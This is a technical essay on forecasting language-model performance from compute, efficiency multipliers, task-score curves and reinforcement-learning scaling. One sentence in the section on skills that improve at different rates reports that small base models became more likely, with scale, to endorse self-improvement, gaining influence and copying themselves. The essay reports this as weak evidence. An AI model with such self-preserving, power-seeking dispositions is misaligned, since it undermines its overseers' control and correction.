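L(C) = E + A(MC)^-α = E + (AM^-α)C^-α

Only the coefficient has changed, so on a logarithmic chart of the reducible loss, the new line runs parallel to the old one. The compute multiplier, M, is therefore the same at every scale, and a developer can measure it with small models and rely on it for large ones. Some optimisers seem to behave this way. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports power laws with nearly identical exponents for three optimisers. AdamW, the usual choice, needed 1.55 times as much compute as the newer Muon to reach the same loss, and 2.01 times as much as a modified Muon.

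If the exponent changes, there is no single multiplier. When two recipes tie at a compute budget C₀, the multiplier for a new model trained with compute C is

(C/C₀)^(α_new/α_old - 1)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new recipe raises the exponent from 0.15 to 0.18 and that the old and new recipes perform equally well at 10^18 FLOP. At 10^20 FLOP, the new recipe performs as well as the old one would with 2.5 times the compute, and at 10^26 FLOP, as well as the old one would with 40 times the compute. At 10^16 FLOP, the old recipe would need only 0.4 times the compute to match the new one, so a researcher with a small budget would conclude that the new recipe wastes compute.

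The best choice of data can also change with scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a raw sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. For a model with 15 million parameters, the raw text seemed unlikely ever to match four of the filtered versions. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text beat all five after enough passes through the data. The paper estimates that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, raw text could become the best choice at about 10^30 FLOP. That is about 8,000 times the compute of the trillion-parameter example, so filtering should still help at today's scale.

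Poor tuning can look like a change of slope. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), Muon kept a gain of about 1.4 times over AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but only under a careful rule for adjusting its settings to each model size. Under a rule that works well for AdamW, the gain fell below 1.1 times at the largest size. Published figures for Muon range from 1.1 to 2 times, and *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) attributes part of that range to comparisons that set AdamW's learning rate too low.

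### The "secret sauce" study

Outsiders cannot run the hidden recipes, but they can compare the finished models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They calculated each model's training compute as 6ND and collected its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects. After correcting each score y for random guessing, they converted it to log-odds, ln(y/(1 - y)), which keep rising steadily where a percentage would flatten out near 100%. They then fitted

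log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect measures progress shared across the field and has one value for each of three release periods. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the title, measures how much better one company's models score than others with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

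Dividing any of these effects by 0.789 gives the base-10 logarithm of the equivalent compute multiplier. The period effect rose by 0.692 between the first period and the last, so shared progress had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute (10^(0.692/0.789)). DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as effectively as small developers did, and Microsoft 60.5 times as effectively. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. Among the ten main developers, after allowing for developer and release period, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. Most of the uncertainty about a model's efficiency therefore remains even when we know which company trained it.

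The coefficient can also be used to estimate how much a hidden improvement would make a forecast too low. A tenfold gain in efficiency that outsiders don't know about adds 0.79 to the log-odds, so a model they expected to score 50% would score about 69%. A model expected to score 20% would score 35%, and one expected to score 90% would score 95%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. They compared the top scorer of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B at 30.2%, with that of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 84.6%. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. More compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the companies 0.3, while the remainder reduced the total by 1.3. By their figures, GPT-4.5 had about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, far more than any of the multipliers. Compute's large role is encouraging for forecasters,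 because outsiders can estimate compute much better than hidden methods, but it applies only to the top scorers. Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and differences specific to individual models explained 47%.

### Problems with the 80–90% figure

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai that implies 10^27.6 FLOP. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute would have contributed 2.1 to the rise instead of 2.9, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient for its size.

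They reran the analysis without the 16 models that relied on such estimates, and compute was still the largest contributor at the frontier. The top scorer then became DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each token. Its training compute therefore depends on its active parameters, not the total. DeepSeek reported 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The active parameters give about 10^24.5 FLOP, but the study lists 10^25.8, which matches the total. With the lower figure, compute's contribution to the improvement over Llama 2 70B drops from 1.5 to about 0.5, out of a rise of 1.8. Correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the fitted slope, so 0.5 is provisional, but the rerun supports the 80–90% figure less than it seems to.

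The slope also depends on which models go into the fit. It was 1.096 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.467 for the larger half. At the lower slope, a hidden tenfold gain would lift a score from 50% to only 61%. The lower slope also raises the multiplier: the period effect for large models, 0.799, is equivalent to 10^(0.799/0.467), or 51 times the compute, instead of 7.5 times, even though the effects on the scores themselves are similar (0.80 and 0.69). A forecaster should therefore take the slope and the multiplier from the same regression, since mixing them can produce large errors.

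The study's data also limit how far its results apply to current models. The sample ends in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The main result comes from a single benchmark. On another, a set of hard mathematics problems called MATH Level 5, compute was still the main factor at the frontier, but shared progress was higher, at 11 times, as was the spread within developers, at 186 times.

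Some of the efficient small models may score well because they learned from larger ones. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large "teacher". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance while using 3% of the compute. Researchers usually don't count the teacher's compute, so the small model appears extremely efficient. A company training the world's largest model has no larger teacher to learn from. The same article mentions the Phi models, which Microsoft trained heavily on synthetic text, so Microsoft's multiplier of 60.5 may be a poor guide to the frontier.

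### Efficiency gains that grow with scale

Mertens and colleagues assumed in their main regression that compute has the same slope in every period. When they let the slope vary, it was 0.642 in the first period and higher by 0.128 and 0.160 in the next two. Neither increase was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 0.17 and 0.19, so the test could easily have missed a real change of this size.

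An older, widely used estimate also relies on constant multipliers. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or a factor of roughly three each year. They considered changes in the exponents but judged them negligible in their data.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced its modern components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed. The improvements they tested reduced compute by a factor of less than 10 in total, and including published estimates for others brought the total to less than 100. Multiplying separate gains also overstated the benefit. For four components,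 the separate gains multiplied to 3.43 times, but the combined gain was only 1.33 times when the team changed all four at once.

They then trained Transformers at a range of sizes alongside LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The reducible loss fell as C^-0.093 for the modern Transformer and as C^-0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. For a "retro" Transformer with the four older components, the loss fell as C^-0.089, so later refinements had barely changed the slope.

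Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the frontier in 2023, gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla paper's better balance between model size and amount of training text a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold. On this account, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady stream of inventions came from these two, whose benefits grew as compute budgets grew.

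The measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the same series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models improves by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary Transformers, because they assume a constant twofold advantage over Transformers. The refitted Chinchilla formula already describes Transformers with a good balance of model size and training text, so adding the two largest gains to it would count them twice.

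The size of the total is very uncertain. Epoch AI objects that the team measured LSTMs only below 10^17 FLOP and extended the lines by five orders of magnitude or more. The total falls to 485 if the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller, and rises to 35,860 if it is 25% larger. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. Better tuning might also shrink the gap, because little has been published on how to train large LSTMs well.

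### Later evidence for and against

The best support for scale dependence comes from mixture-of-experts models. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the multiplier over ordinary Transformers rises as a power of compute. They predicted that a suitable design would be worth more than seven times the compute at 10^22 FLOP. They then trained a model with 0.85 billion active parameters, which matched an ordinary 6.1-billion-parameter model trained on the same trillion tokens. This confirms the size of the gain at one scale, but not that it grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites the result to argue that Gundlach and colleagues understated scale dependence by assuming a constant multiplier of two. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*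 (2026) also accepts that past progress favoured large training runs, and rejects the model with a constant multiplier.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue by contrast that general features of Transformers fix the exponents, so changes to data or architecture affect only the coefficients. In their theory, the loss from limited text falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of tokens, and the loss from limited model size falls in the same way with the number of parameters. When compute C is divided well between model size and text, the reducible loss falls as C^(-1/6). They found that these exponents fit the recovered Chinchilla runs and two other model families well.

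This need not contradict the LSTM result. Part of the theory depends on how Transformer layers average out one another's errors, so an LSTM may follow a different law. The slope could have changed when the field adopted Transformers and stayed fixed since. The growing advantage of mixture-of-experts models is harder to reconcile with the theory, because those models are Transformers too. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (Ramani and Jain, 2026) found that a better optimiser raised the exponent from 0.12 to 0.31 in a simplified mathematical model of learning, but left open whether this happens in large language models. The experiments with Muon suggest that it mostly does not.

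Gains from better text could grow or shrink with scale. In Patel and Han's experiments, better designs and better text together raised efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year. They warn that their small runs miss techniques that matter mainly in large models, such as ones that keep training stable. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more, because large ones have the capacity to learn from messy text.

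### The correction to carry forward

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Public designs and text, up to 10^19 FLOP |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | 2012 to 2023 at the frontier, mostly the move to Transformers |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times (95% interval 1.5 to 64) | Pretraining |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 times | MMLU-Pro scores, with 7.5 times spread over about 1.6 years |
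| Epoch AI | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) | A best guess that includes training after pretraining |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that estimates of this rate differ by an order of magnitude and calls for better data on frontier models. Until such data are available, a reasonable correction for pretraining is a factor of 3 per year, with a range of 1.5 to 10. The lower end is close to what public recipes achieved in small experiments. The upper end is Epoch AI's central guess, which is too high for a central value here because it includes reinforcement learning. A forecaster who adds reinforcement learning separately would count it twice.

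The correction hardly changes a forecast of loss. Over the four and a half years since the Chinchilla paper, the range compounds to a factor of between 6 and 32,000. Multiplying the compute of the trillion-parameter example by these factors, with model size and training text growing equally, lowers the refitted forecast from 1.88 to between 1.86 and 1.83. Even the larger drop is smaller than the uncertainty about the irreducible loss.

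The multiplier matters far more for task scores, and it is better to start from a recent model with known compute than from a law fitted in 2022. The forecaster also has to allow for how much individual models differ. A 41-fold gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is about a factor of 6.4 either side of the middle. If this error is independent of the error in the yearly rate, and 1.5 to 10 is treated as an 80% range for that rate, the multiplier for one model a year ahead is 3, with an 80% range of roughly 0.4 to 24. At a slope of 0.789, a model that would score 50% with last year's methods should score 59%, with a range of 42% to 75%.

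This range assumes that the slope stays the same. The small difference in slope between the retro and modern Transformers would raise a multiplier only 1.5-fold over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, which the range easily covers. If a company secretly adopted a design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, the multiplier would grow 36-fold over the same increase in compute, and the forecast would be far too low.

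## Converting predicted loss into predicted performance on tasks

A forecaster who predicts a loss of 1.88 for a future model still does not know whether the model will pass an exam or fix a program. The usual method predicts the loss from training compute, then the task score from the loss. Developers have had some success with it on their own models. Outsiders find it less reliable, because many tasks do not follow a simple curve and the right curve depends on training data they cannot see. They can often do better by comparing the scores of existing models instead of going through loss.

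### From compute to loss to score

The first step is a scaling law. Some researchers use one to predict loss on general text. Others predict the task loss, which is the negative log probability that a model gives to the correct answers of the test itself. For the second step, they collect models with known losses and scores and fit an S-shaped curve such as

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L - L₀)))

where L is the loss, b is the score from random guessing, a is the distance from there to the highest possible score, L₀ is the loss at which a model is halfway up the curve, and k sets the steepness. A weak model can improve its loss for a long time while its score stays near b. Around L₀ the score climbs quickly, and it levels off when few questions remain to be won.

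How much an error in the loss changes the predicted score depends on where the model sits on this curve. Suppose three invented multiple-choice tests all have b = 25%, a = 70% and k = 20, but their midpoints are 2.08 (easy), 1.88 (medium) and 1.68 (hard). The table gives the scores of the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier, at its forecast loss of 1.88 and at both ends of the range around that forecast.

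| Test | Loss 1.94 | Loss 1.88 | Loss 1.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Medium | 41% | 60% | 79% |
| Hard | 25% | 26% | 29% |

An error of 0.06 in the loss changes the easy and hard scores by at most 3 points and the medium score by 19 points. By comparison, ten times more compute would lower this model's loss by about 0.02 under the refitted Chinchilla formula, which would raise the medium score from 60% to only 67%.

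The small errors on the hard test are misleading because they were calculated as if the forecaster knew where the curve starts to rise. Suppose that every existing model has a loss of 2.10 or more. For these models, the medium curve and another curve with k = 12 and a midpoint of 1.74 differ by at most 0.2 points, which is too little for an ordinary test to detect. But at a loss of 1.88, the medium curve gives 60% and the other gives 36%. OpenAI avoided this difficulty in its GPT-4 forecast by leaving out the coding problems that small models never solved.

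### Meta's forecast for Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), describes a successful two-step forecast. Meta predicted how its largest model, with 405 billion parameters and 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, would score on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. It trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on compute budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and found the best model size for each budget. It then fitted a line relating these models' task loss to compute, and an S-shaped curve relating task loss to accuracy. The forecast was slightly below the final score, even though the large model used 3,800 times the compute of the largest run used to fit the line.

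The second step required less extrapolation because Meta fitted the S-shaped curve to its older Llama 2 models as well. The largest of these had 70 billion parameters and used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than 80 times the compute of the largest small-scale run and 1/45 of the target. Without these models, Meta would have had much less evidence about the upper part of the curve. ARC Challenge is the only benchmark for which the report shows such a forecast, and Meta published it when it already knew the result.

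Outsiders can predict accuracy from task loss more easily than they can predict task loss from compute. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) used their own models to fit curves for both steps on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They then checked the fit on three public model families (OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3). Task loss predicted accuracy well in all of them, despite their different training data. Compute predicted task loss reliably within the team's own models, which shared a training recipe. An outsider can therefore use public models to fit the curve from task loss to accuracy, but lacks the small models trained on a closed company's data that are needed to predict task loss for that company's larger models.

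### How many tasks scale predictably

One successful benchmark is weak evidence about the next. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that 18 of them, or 39%, scaled predictably. They counted a task as predictable if its score lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, as in

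score = a·e^(cL) + b

where a, b and c are fitted constants. They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. In some, scores fell as the models improved, and in others they rose and fell by turns. Some tasks improved with a great deal of noise, some showed no trend, and some stayed flat and then jumped.

The earlier study, *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025), has a more optimistic title, but the two conclusions are compatible. It reported smooth scaling for tasks taken together, and an average can be smooth even when many of its parts are not. The 39% figure also understates how predictable performance is on tasks where it stays flat and then jumps. An S-shaped curve can describe these tasks well, but only if some of the models used to fit it have already reached the steep part.

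Even a predictable task may follow a different curve in another study. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two public text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage. Both sets of models followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4, but when it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the same change in how loss was measured reversed which training collection looked better. An outsider who takes a loss from one paper and a curve from another can therefore make a large error even if both are correct.

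Lourie, Hu and Cho also compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in the other, which used more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Irregularities like these come partly from current ways of testing models, and the researchers acknowledge that better techniques may remove some of them.

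Multiple-choice scoring is one reason accuracy is hard to predict from loss. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.30. It gets the question right if the three wrong answers have 0.23 or 0.24 each, but wrong if one of them has 0.40. The task loss is 1.20 in both cases because it depends only on the correct answer's probability. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and traced much of the unpredictability to the comparison between right and wrong answers. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires predicting how the probabilities of both the right answer and the specific wrong answers change with scale.

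The format of the question also affects accuracy and how well scale predicts loss. When Held and colleagues had models answer MMLU questions with a letter, accuracy reached 82.0%, but scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss. When they removed the list of options and scored the text of each answer, scale explained 68%, but accuracy peaked at 57.7%. A third format, which listed the options and scored each letter together with its text, kept most of both advantages, with scale explaining 61% of the variation and accuracy reaching 81.3%.

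Predicting task performance may not require the loss when the training recipe stays the same. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that accuracy then often follows a simple law in training compute. A developer can keep its recipe fixed for a series of test runs, but someone comparing models from several companies can't control how they were trained.

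*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured the error that remains when the forecast of loss is perfect. S-shaped curves were used to predict each model's accuracy from its true loss, and the predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks. On MMLU, the error was 3.6 points, hardly better than the 3.9 points from always guessing the average score. Errors were about four times as high for unfamiliar model families as for repeat runs of familiar models. A small neural network that also used the scores from the first fifth of each training run cut the average error to 1.99 points. Most of the gain came from those early scores, which outsiders do not have for a closed model.

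Differences in training data probably explain much of the trouble with unfamiliar model families. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pretraining data are the same, even if their size, architecture or tokenizer differs. Lourie and colleagues rely on this finding in their 2026 study of small models. When the data differ, loss on general text is a poor guide to capabilities. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Patel, Reddy and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by their loss on ordinary web text. The correlation with the models' ranks on six hard benchmarks was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

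The correlation rose to 0.81 when Patel and colleagues instead measured how closely each model's predictions followed worked solutions written by stronger models. They chose and weighted these measures using other benchmarks, so the test scores did not influence the choice. The method needs a model's probabilities for every possible next token, so outsiders can apply it only to models they can run themselves.

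### Predicting one score from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) predicted task performance without using loss or training new models. They collected the scores of 77 public base models, from 21 families, on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis to find the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three together accounted for about 97%.

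If S stands for a model's position on these three measures, their law has two parts:

log-odds of the task score = β·S + α

S = θ·log(C) + ν

The constants α and β depend on the task, not the model. θ and ν depend on the model family, because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The law can also express a model's ability as the compute the Llama 2 family would have needed to match it, which is another form of compute multiplier.

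To test the law, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model, 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and predicted the scores of 30 models above that limit. The tasks included some that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain scale. The law often predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance, and it was much more accurate than a curve based on compute alone. Unlike OpenAI and Meta, the team published its fitted laws before it knew the outcomes. Four months later, it checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were still fairly accurate.

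They also used results from models no stronger than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's performance as an agent on tasks that take many steps. That test is less convincing because they held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

These tests all started from the new model's own scores on standard benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's results on short questions to predict its results on longer tasks, which is useful only after a company has released the model. To forecast an unreleased model, an outsider has to calculate S from compute, which requires the constants θ and ν for the model's family. If a company uses new methods and doesn't disclose its compute, those constants are as hard to estimate as the hidden efficiency gains.

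### The best score for a given amount of compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that a good developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and current post-training methods, rather than predicting the score of a particular model. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 of their own, covering models from 2022 to 2026.

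For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against the logarithm of compute, set so that 98% of models would score below it. The fitting method penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best models. They didn't fit the curve to the highest score at each level of compute, because that score may be a fluke or the result of training on the test. One model with a billion parameters, whose name includes the word "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%.

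| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated attainable score at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning about stories | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves last by dividing the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting a curve to one period and checking it on the next. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models scored above the curve. The team also evaluated additional models released up to March 2026. The old curves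 still marked the upper limit on most tasks, but several models exceeded it in mathematics.

This is a fairly easy test to pass. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the share of models below the S-shaped curve missed its target by 2.2 percentage points, but the share below a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6. The team also checked each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered. The results therefore support using the curves for new models similar in size to those in the data, but they do not test forecasts for larger models, which are usually the forecasts people want at the frontier.

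In a separate fit by model size and date, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15% to 52%. Training such a model on 13 trillion tokens uses 10^24 FLOP, so the table's 53.9% for mathematics is probably far too low for a model trained with the latest methods.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves to frontier models, including many closed ones, using public estimates of their compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, rose clearly with compute. Scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, showed no pattern. The paper does not explain the difference, but its other results suggest two reasons.

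One explanation is the training done after the base model. On MMLU-Pro, base models already scored close to the best that later training achieved, but on MATH Level 5 and IFEval they scored far below it. The compute figures count only pretraining, so a company that does a lot of later training can beat a rival with a much larger base model. The other explanation is a ceiling effect. If a 13-billion-parameter model can score 94%, a larger one has almost no room to improve. The sample of frontier models was also small and the compute estimates were rough, but these problems should have made the GPQA Diamond results noisier as well.

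### Skills that improve at different rates

A forecast of average performance can hide large differences between skills. Held and colleagues measured these differences by dividing one error by another. If each error falls as a power of compute, their ratio is also a power law:

G(C) = γ·C^(β₁ - β₂)

where β₁ is the rate of improvement on the reference skill and β₂ the rate on the skill of interest. If β₂ is larger, the gap narrows with scale. They trained 255 models on budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP, with 85 models on each of three text collections.

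On MMLU, the gaps between subjects narrowed. With one collection, the loss fell over the range from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and engineering questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions, so the humanities loss went from 29% higher to 3% higher. Extending the same law by another factor of 100 in compute would make the humanities loss 17% lower than the science loss. This is implausible, and it shows how quickly a simple law for a gap can fail outside its range.

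Other gaps widened with more compute. For each tenfold increase, the models improved by 0.3 to 0.5% on written Canadian English and worsened by 0.5 to 0.9% on Sri Lankan English, relative to their performance on American English. Performance tended to improve faster on varieties with more speakers online. The order of the varieties can also change. With one text collection, the models did worse on Singaporean English than on Nigerian English below 6 × 10^19 FLOP, but better above it.

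The models also became more likely to endorse statements about self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves, but not statements about scheming or resisting correction. These results come from small base models choosing between written answers, so they are weak evidence about how a finished frontier model would act.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, only the measure of general ability rose with compute. The next two principal components, which separate models with different strengths, stayed almost flat, so compute does little to predict what a new model will be especially good at. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found similar differences in strengths among 34 recent models from ten developers, using mostly the companies' own figures. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, correlated at 0.72 with scores on GPQA Diamond, a science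 test, but a model's coding score predicted its science score only to within about 16 points either way.

### Which targets outsiders can forecast

Outsiders are most likely to forecast scores accurately on tests of knowledge and broad reasoning, such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BBH, as long as many public models already score well above chance and the new model's compute is not far above theirs. Fitting a curve directly from compute to score usually works better than going through loss, since it doesn't require an estimate of a closed model's loss. An average over several benchmarks is safer to forecast than a score on any one of them. Once a company has released a model, outsiders can also use the model's scores on standard benchmarks to make a reasonable estimate of its performance on related tests that nobody has run yet.

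Pretraining compute alone predicts performance on competition mathematics and instruction following poorly, because later training changes those scores so much. Public data also help little with forecasting a task on which every existing model scores near chance, because they do not show when scores will start to rise steeply. A developer can sometimes see progress earlier by measuring the task loss of its own small models. Outsiders can do the same with open-weight models, but they must assume that a closed model learns the task at a similar rate if they want to apply the result to it.

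## Adding reinforcement learning when most of its scaling data are private

Much of developers' training after pretraining is now RL. A forecast that covers only the base model will be too low, but it is hard to know by how much. Researchers have published a formula for the gains from RL, but they have tested it only over two- to threefold increases in compute, on runs perhaps a hundred times smaller than a frontier developer's. Companies have published their own curves, but without usable compute figures.

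### Gains that pretraining loss misses

In RL for reasoning, the model attempts each training problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. The base model's loss is fixed before RL begins, so two models built on the same base have the same pretraining loss, however much RL each has had.

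OpenAI's models may be the clearest case. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. The table gives these models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks and scales so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

| Model | Release | ECI |
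|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

If SemiAnalysis is right, OpenAI gained 21 points in 15 months without a new base model. OpenAI did scale up pretraining for GPT-4.5, which scored only 11 points more than the original GPT-4.

Not all of the 21 points came from RL compute, because these models also use more compute to answer. RL teaches a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. RL training uses compute once, but the chain of thought uses it every time the model answers a question, so a forecaster has to count the two separately. In OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, the model solved 74% of the problems on AIME, the American mathematics competition, with one attempt at each. With the same trained model, taking the most common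 answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

### What companies have shown

The same post contained two charts that became the best-known evidence on RL scaling. They show o1's accuracy on AIME rising fairly steadily with compute on a logarithmic scale, one for compute used in RL training and the other for compute used in answering. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, so outsiders can see how much accuracy rose for a given multiple of compute but not how many operations any point took. A forecaster therefore can't place a new model on the line, even with a good estimate of its RL compute.

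Later disclosures have added little to this. OpenAI's launch video for o3 extended the training curve to ten times more compute. In July 2025, xAI's launch video for Grok 4 showed a chart in which the model's RL compute was about equal to its pretraining compute. The chart is useful for estimating budgets but doesn't relate compute to performance. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) plotted success rates on the training problems, which rose in proportion to the logarithm of RL compute, and smooth gains on problems the model had not trained on. Meta measured compute in training steps, and a step can involve any number of attempts of any length, so these charts cannot be compared with another company's.

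Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that "we're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". Amodei said that other companies had reported scores on mathematics contests rising with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of RL tasks. His statement has some value as evidence because he can see the company's internal curves and the claim covers far more than mathematics. But he gave no chart, slope, range of compute or list of tasks, so a forecaster can conclude only that Anthropic expected more RL to keep helping.

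Patel had just remarked that no scaling law for RL was publicly known. That was true for frontier models, but a group working mostly at Meta had published one for smaller models four months earlier.

### The S-shaped law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, where a GPU-hour is an hour's work by one graphics processor. They described the results with the formula

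R(C) = R₀ + (A - R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R(C) is the pass rate after RL compute C and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which it has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. A determines how good the model can get, and B and C_mid determine how quickly it gets there.

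Suppose a model starts at 35% (an invented figure) and has the ceiling of 64.5% and the B of 1.70 from the study's largest run. It reaches 49.8% at C_mid, 57.6% at twice that compute, 61.9% at four times and 63.7% at eight times. The gain falls from almost 8 points in the first doubling after C_mid to less than 2 in the third.

In most experiments, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 math problems, holding back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve. When fitting the curve, the team left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rises fast and does not yet follow the S-shape.

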